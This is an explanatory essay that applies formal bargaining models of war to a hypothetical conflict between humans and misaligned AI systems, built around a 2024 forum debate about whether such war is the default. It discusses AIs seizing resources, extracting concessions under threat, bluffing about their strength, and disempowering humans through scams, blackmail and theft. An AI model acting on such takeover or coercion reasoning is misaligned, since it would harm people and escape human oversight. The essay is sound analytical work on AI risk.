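# Is war between advanced AI and humans the default outcome? What bargaining models of war imply

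## What is the dispute about?

Bargaining models of war, which come from economics and political science, treat war as a failed negotiation. Two sides dispute something valuable. Each might win it by fighting, but fighting destroys lives and property. In the simplest models, if the two sides agree about their relative strength and can keep their promises, there is always some division of the stakes that both prefer to war. Because wars still happen, much of the research is about which of these conditions failed.

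Several writers have applied this way of thinking to a possible conflict between humans and advanced artificial intelligence. They imagine AI systems that plan ahead, control substantial resources and pursue goals that humans do not share. Such systems would want some of the same things as humans, and the two sides could either fight over them or divide them. In April 2024 two writers on AI risk, Wei Dai and Matthew Barnett, disagreed about which to expect. Dai suggested that war may be the default, while Barnett agreed only that this was plausible.

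### The exchange of April 2024

Their disagreement grew out of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024), in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung defined disempowerment as any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. Extinction is the extreme case. A milder case is like the situation of chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what humans decide.

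The argument has five premises:

1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, somebody will, because the commercial and military incentives are strong and many actors will have the means.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, which for Dung means that it does not try to do what its designers want.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
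5. If AI capable of disempowering humanity tries to do so, it will succeed.

The last premise is close to true by definition, since Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed on trying.

The fourth premise introduces war. Dung based it on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. An AI with an arbitrary goal does better if nobody can switch it off and if it controls what humans now control. Dung recognized that usefulness alone is not enough. An AI will pursue an intermediate aim if it believes that it can reach the aim, that reaching it would help, and that it would lose little compared with what it would gain. Dung thought disempowering humanity would typically meet the last condition, because a sufficiently capable AI might need few resources to do it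 and would gain enormous ones. Barnett's objection mainly concerns this estimate of the AI's losses.

Leong (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 April under the same title, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Barnett commented that day. Among many other objections, he wrote that the argument proves too much, because large countries are also very powerful and do not share everyone else's goals, yet they do not try to take over the world. He took the usual explanation in social science to be that war is risky and wastes resources that trade and compromise would preserve, with moral restraint playing little part. He also anticipated the reply that no human group is strong enough to try. He answered that one can easily pick out a set of people who hold more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take control if they united, but they do not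 unite, and AIs might not either.

Dung was mostly unpersuaded by the comparison. Dung thought that a human agent with a single purpose, enough power, and no concern for the freedom or welfare of others would plausibly try to take control of humanity. If the agent were less unified or cared even a little about others, the outcome would be hard to predict. This is a large concession, since a real population of AIs could be less unified or care somewhat about others.

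In his second comment, at 18:03, Barnett argued that total indifference would not produce war either. He cited *Rationalist explanations for war*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon and the standard source for the bargaining approach. Barnett pointed out that simple economic models already assume that each person's preferences have nothing in common with a stranger's. Economists have extended this assumption to firms, countries and alliances, and the resulting models rarely predict that war is normal. On his reading, then, neither conflicting values nor unequal power is enough to make these models predict war instead of peace. He compared AIs to genetically engineered humans and to human minds copied onto computers. Most people he had asked expected both groups to trade with ordinary humans, even after becoming far more powerful. Defenders of the AI-risk argument attributed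 this to shared values, while Barnett attributed it to the costs of war.

He wrote that trade is usually better than war between rational parties who have adequate information and can negotiate successfully. Dai's reply on 17 April was largely about how often these conditions hold.

Dai had looked into the research and got the impression that economists were still confused about war. The simplest model predicts a settlement. Researchers have proposed more realistic models, but as far as he knew they had not agreed on which one best explains actual wars. He therefore saw no strong reason to defer to this literature over one's own judgement. He also described how war could easily happen if the AI side thinks it will win with 99% probability, the humans think they have a 50% chance, and each side refuses any deal worse than what it expects from fighting. Their demands then add up to more than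 there is to share. Dai reasoned from cases like this that many of the ways reality can depart from the simplest model lead to fighting, so for consequentialist agents war "may well be the default in some sense". He added that humans have often gone to war, so empathy and altruism must contribute something to the present relative peace.

Barnett replied that he agreed human irrationality could lead to war with AIs, if the claim was that such a war is "merely plausible (say >10% chance)", but he rejected the word "default". He argued that humans are already irrational, yet most people at any given time do not live in a war zone. He questioned why replacing one of two irrational parties with a more rational one would lead to more war. He also did not accept the point about empathy, because people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common.

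Dai's next comment, at 06:14, gave two reasons why a conflict with AIs might differ from one among humans. The first was that people can judge their chances in a human war from a long record of earlier wars, but no such record exists for wars with AIs, so wildly wrong beliefs are more likely. The second, which he called perhaps a more likely cause of war, was the lack of any arrangement for keeping the peace that both sides would trust and that would leave them better off than war. Humans who accepted a deal might not know whether the AIs would take everything later, once they were stronger. Even if the AIs devised a guarantee that worked, the humans might be unable to tell it from a trick.

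Barnett's next comment, at 07:39, responded to a remark by Dai about AI policy and did not address guarantees. He therefore did not respond in the thread to the cause of war that Dai ranked highest.

The two positions are closer than the words "default" and "plausible" suggest. Dai hedged the claim twice and gave no probability. Barnett gave only a lower bound, "more than 10%", which is compatible with 15% or 45%. Dai was also writing about consequentialist agents in general, whereas Barnett was discussing humans and AIs, and Dai says that empathy partly restrains humans.

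### Agents, war and the peaceful loss of power

A consequentialist agent chooses the actions it expects to best serve its goals, which can be anything. The term implies nothing about morality. Such an agent keeps the peace when it expects peace to serve its goals better than fighting would. Humans fit this description only partly, since many keep promises or spare the weak without working out what they gain by it.

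For the question of war, a misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of humans. This is narrower than Dung's definition, which also includes an AI that ignores its designers' instructions and pursues a harmless goal, because such an AI would have little reason to fight anyone.

The definition of war comes from the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whose *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (*AI and Society*, 2025) applied the bargaining model to AI at length. He defines war as large-scale, sustained violent conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. The AI side need not have a state or an army. It could be one very capable system, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or union of different AIs, and the fighting could be a civil war inside an existing country.

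Humans could also lose most of their power without a war. In his first comment, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, humans live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett found the first acceptable and considered it more or less the default outcome of AI. Dung answered that the paper was chiefly about the second.

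Barnett returned to the theme in January 2025, in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), a post linking to a paper on how humans might lose their influence to AI step by step. He compared this to the aristocracy's loss of influence through the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. Dai had been much gloomier about a peaceful transition, predicting in his 06:14 comment that humans who agreed to peace would most likely lose what they had before long, perhaps gradually, through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft. They would consume a great deal and produce little, and he noted that such classes have often fared badly, as landlords did after communist takeovers.

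These outcomes need to be kept separate from war, because the bargaining model predicts whether two sides will fight, not whether the terms of peace will be good. A side that would probably lose a war can expect a small share in any settlement, and a deal that left humans with 1% of the world's income would still count as a settlement. Someone can therefore agree with Barnett that war is unlikely and still expect humans to do badly. Reasons to expect a bleak future for humans are also not, by themselves, reasons to expect a war.

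### Which AIs the bargaining model covers

Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with three features. Their goals conflict with human goals, since otherwise there would be nothing to bargain over. They can reason strategically, which means they can anticipate others' decisions and plan accordingly. And they have roughly human-level power.

The restriction on power is the most open to dispute. Goldstein holds that there is a wide middle range between an AI too weak to pose much danger and one so strong that it has no need to bargain. He compares the second case to humans stepping on anthills, because the stronger side's losses from conflict shrink towards nothing as the gap in power widens. One reader of the online post that introduced the paper rejected the assumption of a wide middle range. If AIs pass through that range quickly, the bargaining model applies only for a short time, although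 what happens in that time could still have large consequences.

Goldstein also assumes that both sides act more or less rationally, so Dai's example of human overconfidence goes beyond his basic set-up. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war, because humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win and to distrust each other's promises. This is a stronger claim than saying war is plausible, but he does not call war the default. He says the paper was partly inspired by a comment thread between Barnett and Dai on LessWrong, a related forum, so he may have had another of their exchanges in mind.

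Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks why intelligent and rational AIs would ever accept an outcome that all of them like less than some available alternative. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that earlier writers neglected the danger that an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a game in which humans either trust an AI or strike first, and conflict is the only stable outcome once the AI's incentive to confront them is high enough. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, warn that strategic competition between humans and misaligned AIs could end in catastrophic violence, and look to legal rights for AIs as a way to protect humans. *Human-AI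 Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal bargaining model which implies that an uncaring AI with strong bargaining power can leave humans worse off than when they started, even while it depends on them entirely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* sketches how AIs might bargain with one another when they can bind themselves in advance.

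Whether Dai or Barnett was closer to the truth depends on three questions. The first is what the simplest model predicts and which assumptions that prediction needs. The second is how strong the departures from the model are. A departure is a realistic condition that breaks one of those assumptions, and it can be present but too weak to prevent a settlement, so a long list of departures does not by itself show that war is likely. The third is what would have to be true for war to count as the "default", a word that Dai qualified with "in some sense" and that neither of them defined.

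## Why does the simplest model of war predict a settlement?

Many explanations of war describe why one side might find fighting attractive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they leave out the harder question of why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

### Deriving the bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources, such as territory, money or computing hardware. The pot's total value is 1, so if A receives a share *x*, B receives the rest, 1 − *x*.

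If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes the whole pot. Fighting reduces A's result by *a* and B's by *b*, in the same units as the pot, whoever wins. Before that reduction, A gets 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages to *p*, so its expected result from war is *p* − *a*. B wins with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected result is 1 − *p* − *b*. These two amounts are the disagreement point, meaning what each side expects to get if they reach no agreement.

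Each side compares a proposed deal with its expected result from war:

- A prefers the deal if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*.
- B prefers the deal if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*. Rearranged, this says that *x* must be less than *p* + *b*.

Both conditions hold whenever *x* lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so a deal is always possible as long as fighting costs something.

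For example, suppose that an AI side has a 70% chance of defeating a human side and that, whoever wins, the AIs would lose 0.1 from the fighting and the humans 0.15. The AIs expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and the humans expect 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. Any deal that gives the AIs between 0.6 and 0.85 of the pot is better for both sides than war. If they settle on 0.75, the AIs get 0.15 more than they would expect from war, and the humans get 0.1 more. Together they gain 0.25, which is the total they would have lost from the fighting.

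In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 is better for both than fighting.

The formula's limits must be kept between 0 and 1, because nobody can receive less than nothing or more than the whole pot. If A has a 95% chance of winning and war would cost B 0.1, then *p* + *b* is 1.05. The upper limit is therefore 1, and B would rather give up the entire pot than fight for it.

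A side with a good chance of winning a war can still do better by settling. If the AIs in the example fought and won, they would end up with 0.9, more than the 0.75 in the deal. But they have to choose before they know the result, and there is a 30% chance that they would lose and be left with −0.1. On average, fighting would leave them with 0.6, which is less than the deal. Fearon adds that even a winner would have done better to get the same result without fighting.

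### When war destroys part of the pot

The political scientist Robert Powell uses a slightly different version in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes what is left. A then expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

A will not accept less than *p*(1 − *d*). B will not accept less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which leaves A at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The difference between A's minimum and maximum is *d*, the fraction that war would have destroyed.

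Goldstein illustrates A's side of this calculation with an even chance of victory (*p* = 0.5) and a war that destroys 20% of the resources (*d* = 0.2). A expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, and B expects the same. A must therefore get at least 0.4, and B's minimum of 0.4 leaves at most 0.6 for A, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning falls to 30%, the range moves down to between 0.24 and 0.44, but its width is still 0.2.

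In Powell's version, destruction reduces only the winner's prize, because a defeated side gets nothing anyway. A side with a 10% chance of winning would expect to lose only 2% of the pot if war destroyed a fifth of it. Fearon's version counts each side's losses separately, and these can include deaths and other harm that it would suffer even in defeat. Fearon's version therefore better fits a war in which the weaker side could suffer terribly.

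### What the two sides want

The derivation does not depend on what A and B would do with the resources. If one wanted land for farming and the other wanted it for data centres, the calculation would be the same. It also assumes that neither side cares about the other and that whatever one gains from the pot, the other loses, so it already covers an AI whose goals have nothing in common with human goals. Barnett's comparison with strangers relies on the same assumption.

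A side's goals affect its cost of war in the model because Fearon measures that cost relative to the value of winning. Suppose A would lose $10 billion of equipment in a war. If A values the disputed resources at $100 billion, then *a* is 0.1. If A values them at $1 trillion, *a* is only 0.01. A side that values the resources more will therefore insist on a larger share, which narrows the bargaining range.

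But the range remains. One deal within it gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning, so A gets *p* and B gets 1 − *p*. A can expect only *p* − *a* from war, and B only 1 − *p* − *b*, so both do better with the deal, however much they want the resources and for whatever purpose. Opposed goals are enough to create a dispute, but in this model they cannot cause a war by themselves.

The exception is a side that values the fighting itself or the destruction of its opponent, because its cost of war could be negative. If A gained 0.2 from fighting and had a 70% chance of winning, and B's cost of war was 0.15, A would demand at least 0.9 while B would concede at most 0.85, so no settlement would satisfy both. Fearon rules this out by assuming that war is costly to both sides. The model therefore covers an AI that wants resources humans are using, but it may not cover one that wants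 humans dead as an end in itself.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble with the stakes. A side that would rather have half the pot for certain than an even chance of everything is risk-averse, and risk aversion widens the bargaining range. A taste for risk can eliminate the range. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the square of a side's share, so that half the pot gives only a quarter of the satisfaction of the whole. With even odds and a cost of 0.1, war gives each side an expected satisfaction of 0.4. Each side would need about 63% of the pot for certain to match that, and they cannot both have that much. Fearon thought that few leaders have had such preferences, because a leader who kept taking these gambles could expect to lose the state. He named Hitler as a possible exception.

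### Why the settlement can be unfair

Under this formula, the weaker side's share can be small. If A has a 95% chance of winning and war would cost each side 2% of the pot, A's share must lie between 93% and 97%. B gets the remaining 3% to 7%, which it still prefers to war. Need, population and past ownership make no difference unless they change the odds or the costs. An imbalance of power moves the bargaining range towards one end, but does not by itself make war more attractive than every deal.

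A settlement also need not preserve the division that existed before the dispute. If the AIs in the earlier example, with a 70% chance of winning, currently hold 0.3 of the pot, they would rather fight than accept that division, because they expect 0.6 from war. The humans expect only 0.15 from war, so they would rather hand over another 0.3 of the pot than resist. The model therefore predicts peace, but only after a large transfer under threat. At most one side can prefer war to the existing division, because the two sides' expected payoffs from war add up to less than the whole pot.

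Where they settle within the range depends on how they negotiate. In one of Fearon's models, A makes a demand and B can only accept it or fight. If A knows B's position exactly, it demands *p* + *b*, or 0.85 in the example, which B barely accepts. In Powell's model, B makes the offer, so B can keep the whole gain from peace and give A only what A expects from war. Both procedures avoid fighting, but the humans in the example would get 0.15 under the first and 0.4 under the second.

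The simplest model predicts that a threatened state that knows its opponent's demands will always satisfy them, however large they are. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of some wars. In the 1930s, Britain was uncertain about Hitler's ambitions and made a series of concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain about his ambitions and less willing to give way. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler wanted to annex land in the East. Better information made war more likely in this case, so something other than missing information must have blocked a settlement.

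### The assumptions behind the prediction

The prediction of a settlement depends on at least seven assumptions. Fearon states some of them explicitly. He builds others into the simplest version of the model and relaxes them later. Each assumption rules out a way bargaining could fail.

1. Both sides agree on the odds. The derivation uses the same *p* for both. If each is optimistic about its own chances, their minimum demands can add up to more than the pot.
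2. Both sides will keep the deal. The calculation stops when they accept a division. If B expects A to come back and take B's share, the promised share is worth less to B than it appears.
3. Their relative power is stable. If A will be stronger next year, it can demand a new division then, and B may prefer to fight now.
4. They can divide the stakes in any proportion. If one side has to take everything, the only possible shares are 0 and 1, and both may lie outside the bargaining range.
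5. War is costly to both sides. If it cost neither side anything, the range would shrink to the single point *p*, where both would be indifferent between war and the deal. A side that could win almost for free would have little to gain from compromise.
6. Each side acts as a unit. The costs *a* and *b* cover everyone on a side. A leader who collects the gains while soldiers and citizens pay the costs might choose a war that is bad for the side as a whole.
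7. Neither side gains by striking first. The model uses the same *p* whoever attacks. If a surprise attack improves the odds, a deal has to give each side enough to make it forgo the surprise.

Powell adds that many models treat peace as free, but each side may have to keep paying for weapons to deter the other. A war that removes the threat can cost less than years of these payments. In the notation above, the room for a deal shrinks from *a* + *b* to *a* + *b* minus what both sides would spend on deterrence.

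Some of these assumptions can fail slightly without preventing a settlement, because a small first-strike advantage or a modest disagreement about the odds uses up only part of the bargaining range. Suppose that each side's cost of war is 0.1 and the true odds are even, so the range is 0.2 wide. If each side overestimates its chance of winning by 0.05, A will demand at least 0.45 and B will concede at most 0.55, so they can still settle. If each overestimates its chance by 0.15, A will demand at least 0.55 and B will concede at most 0.45, so they cannot.

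### When can rational sides still go to war?

Fearon asked which of these failures could lead to war even if both sides were rational and each acted as a unit. He concluded that there are essentially two explanations. The first is private information, where one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to hide or misstate it. The second is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

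The first explanation requires both private information and a reason the two sides do not share it. Fearon argued that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If their information differs, they could in principle share it, and each would then see that there are deals better than war.

They might not share it because each also wants a good deal. Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.1. A does not know B's cost but thinks there is a 75% chance that it is 0.3 and a 25% chance that it is 0.1. If A demands 0.6 of the pot, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.8, B will accept if its cost is 0.3 and fight if its cost is 0.1. The larger demand gives A an average of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. A therefore does better by demanding 0.8 and accepting a 25% risk of war, even though they agree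 about their relative strength.

Asking B how costly it would find war would not help A, because B gets a better deal if A thinks that cost is low, so B will claim a low cost whether or not this is true. To be convincing, B would have to do something that a less determined side would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, which can itself bring war closer. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted some bluster from St Petersburg.

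Commitment problems can produce war even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon describes three kinds, which can arise when one side is about to grow stronger, when a concession would strengthen the side that receives it, or when an attacker has a large advantage. Finland faced the second kind in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns might have given up the islands to avoid a war, but they feared that Stalin would use his improved position to press for more.

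A first-strike advantage can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. Suppose that A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first but only a 30% chance if B does, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.6, and B will hold back only if A gets at most 0.4. No division satisfies both, although both would still prefer many divisions to war if surprise attacks could be prevented. Fearon doubted that this advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, and thought that it more often makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of acceptable settlements.

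Fearon considered a third explanation, stakes that the sides cannot divide, but he found it less convincing. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that loses on one can gain on another or receive money. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Even when a dispute has only two possible outcomes, the sides could take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Fearon accepted that such arrangements are often politically impossible, as when two princes want the same throne, but he thought the obstacle is then usually domestic politics or a similar cause rather than the nature of the stakes.

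Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose that A and B want a prize that only one of them can have, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Each expects 0.4 of the original value from fighting and 0.5 from a coin toss, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from a war, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Powell applied the same argument to sides that enjoy risk, since a lottery gives them the gamble they like without the destruction of war. His argument is convincing as long as the sides could agree on the odds for the lottery, and it leaves enforcement as the main difficulty.

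Of the two causes of war Dai gave in the April 2024 exchange, the lack of a guarantee trusted by both humans and AIs fits this scheme more clearly. It is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Dai's other example, in which AIs and humans disagree widely about the odds, is a rational cause of war only if the two sides have different information that they cannot credibly share. If the humans are simply overconfident, the cause is irrationality, which Fearon left out of his analysis but did not think unimportant.

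Fearon also accepted that private information and the lack of outside enforcement cannot by themselves explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not. States nearly always have private information, and no world government ever enforces their agreements, yet most disputes do not end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the related argument that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient account has to leave the outbreak of war partly to chance.

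## When does disagreement about strength lead to war?

In Dai's example from April 2024, the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war and the humans think they have a 50% chance. At least one side must be wrong, because the two chances add up to 149% instead of 100%. Whether the error leads to war depends on how destructive the war would be.

Let *a* and *b* again stand for the costs of war to the AIs and the humans, as shares of the disputed pot. The AIs will not accept less than 0.99 − *a*. The humans expect 0.5 − *b* from fighting, so they will leave the AIs at most 0.5 + *b*. A deal can satisfy both only if *a* + *b* is at least 0.49, about half the pot. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.15, the AIs demand at least 0.89, the humans concede at most 0.65, and they cannot settle. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the AIs would accept 0.69 and the humans would concede up to 0.8, so they can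 settle even though they disagree about who would win.

The threshold is lower in Powell's version of the model, where war destroys part of the pot and the winner takes the rest. The two sides' minimum demands add up to 1.49 times what survives the war, so they can settle if war would destroy at least about a third of the pot.

In general, the two sides can settle if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 100% plus the total cost of the war, measured as a share of what is at stake. Disagreement can prevent a deal even if only one side thinks it will probably win. If the AIs put their chances at 99% and the humans put theirs at 20%, the estimates add up to 119%, so no deal is possible if the war's total cost is less than 19% of what is at stake.

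### Mistaken optimism and private information

Dai presented the example as a case of human irrationality, but the same numbers could arise because the humans lack information. Suppose the AIs have found a flaw in the power grid's software that the humans don't know about. The humans' estimate of 50% could then be reasonable given what they know.

If the humans lack information, the AIs might change their minds by showing them the flaw, but overconfident humans may dismiss whatever they see. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, describe how such overconfidence can persist. A side that thinks its opponent is incapable of seeing the truth learns nothing from the opponent's willingness to fight, and may even want a war to teach the opponent a lesson.

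Two sides can also know the same facts but disagree about which facts decide wars. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal research, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) give the example of the First World War. England's leaders expected to win because of their country's financial strength, and Germany's because of its military technology and strategy. Humans and AIs could easily disagree in this way. Humans might expect to win because they control factories and power stations, and AIs because they are faster.

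### How a rational side can choose to risk war

Private information can lead to war even if the two sides agree about the odds, as in the earlier example of a hidden cost of war. Suppose this time both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's cost is 0.1 and an 80% chance that it is 0.3. B therefore expects 0.3 from fighting if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high.

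A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. Only two demands are worth considering:

| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.1 (20%) | If B's cost is 0.3 (80%) | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | B fights, A expects 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.82 |

A does better on average with the larger demand, although it knows this brings a 20% risk of war. Compared with the safe demand, A gains 0.12 on average and B loses 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the average amount war destroys.

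The model predicts a 20% chance of war here, so the same reasoning by the same two sides ends in peace four times out of five. The risk of war A will accept depends on the costs. With these figures, A would switch to the safe demand if it thought B was more than 50% likely to have the low cost. But if war cost A only 0.01 and B either 0.01 or 0.3, A would still make the larger demand at a 93% risk of war. We therefore can't infer much about how likely war is just from knowing that one side has private information about its resolve.

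Baliga and Sjöström retell a case from 1778, when Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria. He expected that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight over it. Frederick did fight, which led to the War of the Bavarian Succession.

They also point out that A's chance of winning has no effect on the risk of war in this model. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.65 would raise both of A's possible demands by the same amount and leave the choice between them unchanged. By this reasoning, an AI's strength alone does not make war more likely. But this result depends on the demands being take-it-or-leave-it. In another of Powell's models, where the sides take turns making offers, war is more likely if the existing division of resources does not match the balance of power. That would be the case if AIs had become powerful while humans still owned nearly everything.

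A mediator could prevent this war by proposing that each side receive a share equal to its chance of winning, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both would prefer this to fighting, whatever B's cost. But A would get only 0.6, when it can expect 0.82 by making its own demand. If A can choose the procedure, it has no reason to call in the mediator.

### When strength itself is the secret

The mediator's proposal works because everyone knows the odds of winning. Suppose instead that only the AIs know how strong they are. Strong AIs would win with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.5, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. This time the humans make the offer, and they think there is a 25% chance that the AIs are strong.

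Strong AIs expect 0.8 from war and weak ones expect 0.4. If the humans offer 0.8, the AIs will accept in either case, and the humans keep 0.2. If the humans offer 0.4, weak AIs will accept and leave them with 0.6, but strong AIs will fight, and the humans' expected payoff is then 0. The low offer is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 on average, which is more than 0.2, so rational humans will make it and accept a 25% risk of war. By Slantchev and Tarar's formula, they would make the low offer unless they thought the AIs were at least two-thirds likely to be strong.

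No mediator could remove this risk. Strong AIs will insist on a large share. If they could get it just by claiming to be strong, weak AIs would make the same claim, and the humans would have to give up the large share every time. Humans who think the AIs are probably weak would rather fight than do that. The only way to discourage the bluff is to attach some risk of war to the claim, so that weak AIs prefer a smaller share without that risk. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in such a case if the losses from war are small enough, even if both sides can sign a binding treaty. With the numbers above, their formula implies that the probability of war is at least 10%, however the sides negotiate. If the two sides' total losses from war were 0.3 or more, instead of 0.2, some procedure could guarantee peace.

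A similar result holds when each side has private information about its own strength. If this information could put a side's chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 1, and the total cost of war is 0.2, the probability of war is at least 30%. This minimum rises as the cost of war falls, but it always stays below one half. The actual probability can be higher, but the theorem alone does not imply that war is more likely than peace.

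In this model, uncertainty about the balance of power creates the danger of war. An even balance is not dangerous in itself, because two sides that know they are equally strong can split what is at stake roughly in half.

### Can both sides rationally expect to gain from war?

Many historians and political scientists have explained wars by mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do better by fighting than by settling. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that it cannot explain war between fully rational sides.

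They illustrate the argument with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. Suppose Bob plays only with a 4 or more, which seems to give him a good chance of winning. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob can reason in the same way, so both will play only with a 5 or a 6. A 5 can then at best tie, so they should refuse with a 5 too. Each would then play only with a 6, and they would tie and lose the fee, so they never play.

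If war happens only when both sides choose it, an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that it has good reason to expect success, and a rational side will take this into account. Fey and Ramsay prove that war cannot occur in equilibrium under these conditions. Averaged over all the situations in which the two sides would fight, their chances of winning must add up to 1, so they cannot both gain from a war that also harms them both. The result holds even for some sides that are not fully rational, such as those that ignore bad news. But it can fail if the two sides would disagree even with the same information.

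In Dai's example, humans who put their chances at 50% would see AIs confidently preparing to fight. Fully rational humans would ask what the AIs know and lower their estimate. The two sides' estimates would continue to differ only if the humans failed to do this or if the two sides had started with different assumptions about how such a war would go. The second possibility is plausible because they would have no shared experience of such wars to bring their assumptions closer.

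Slantchev and Tarar replied in 2011 that the proof depends on the unrealistic assumption that either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate. To show the problem with this assumption, they changed the usual model so that the side making offers could always reopen talks after a refusal. In the changed model, war never occurred, but the side that was content with the existing division never conceded anything, because its opponent could not attack without its consent.

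Without that assumption, they argue, war occurs in the basic model exactly when both sides are optimistic. In the earlier example, this means the humans think the AIs are probably weak, and the AIs are actually strong. Fey and Ramsay had objected that the humans stop being optimistic once their offer is refused, since the refusal reveals that the AIs are strong. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only with two levels of strength. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%, and war costs each side 0.1. The best first offer would satisfy only the weakest opponent. A refusal rules out the weakest, but the best second offer would still be too low for the strongest.

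Fey and Ramsay's later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), considers models in which either side can start a war alone. In these models, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism can occur without war. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether optimism should be called the cause. Both pairs of authors accept that rational sides with private information can end up fighting if one can attack without the other's agreement. A conflict with AIs would probably be like this, since neither an AI attack nor a human attempt to shut the AIs down would require the other side's consent. Still, as in the dice game, each side learns something from what the other is prepared to risk, which limits how far apart two rational sides' estimates are likely to remain.

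### Would humans and AIs disagree more than two human sides?

Barnett asked why war should become more likely when a rational AI replaces one of two irrational human sides. If nothing else changes, it shouldn't, because the sum of the two sides' overestimates blocks a settlement, and the replacement reduces that sum. Suppose two human states each overestimate their chances of winning by 0.15, for a total of 0.3. If an AI that judges the odds correctly replaces one of them, the total falls to 0.15.

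Dai's answer was that wars between humans and AIs have no track record. For this to outweigh Barnett's point, humans would have to overestimate their chances of winning by more than the two human states' overestimates combined, or more than 0.3 in this example. In Dai's illustration, the overestimate would be 0.49 if the AIs' estimate of 99% is correct. An error that large is possible, but without a track record humans could also overrate the AIs, in which case they would offer more than they needed to and a settlement would be easier. Dai therefore needs a reason to expect overconfidence in particular.

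Goldstein gives seven reasons why AI strength is unusually hard to judge. Like Dai, he notes the lack of a track record. The fighting might be over information and control of the internet, which has little precedent, and biological and chemical weapons may be useless against machines. Nobody programs an AI's strategies directly, so its developers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals, and it may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it was trained in. It may also make decisions far faster than humans can. Finally, there is no obvious way to convert an AI's score on a standard test, such as a multiple-choice exam, into its chance of winning a war.

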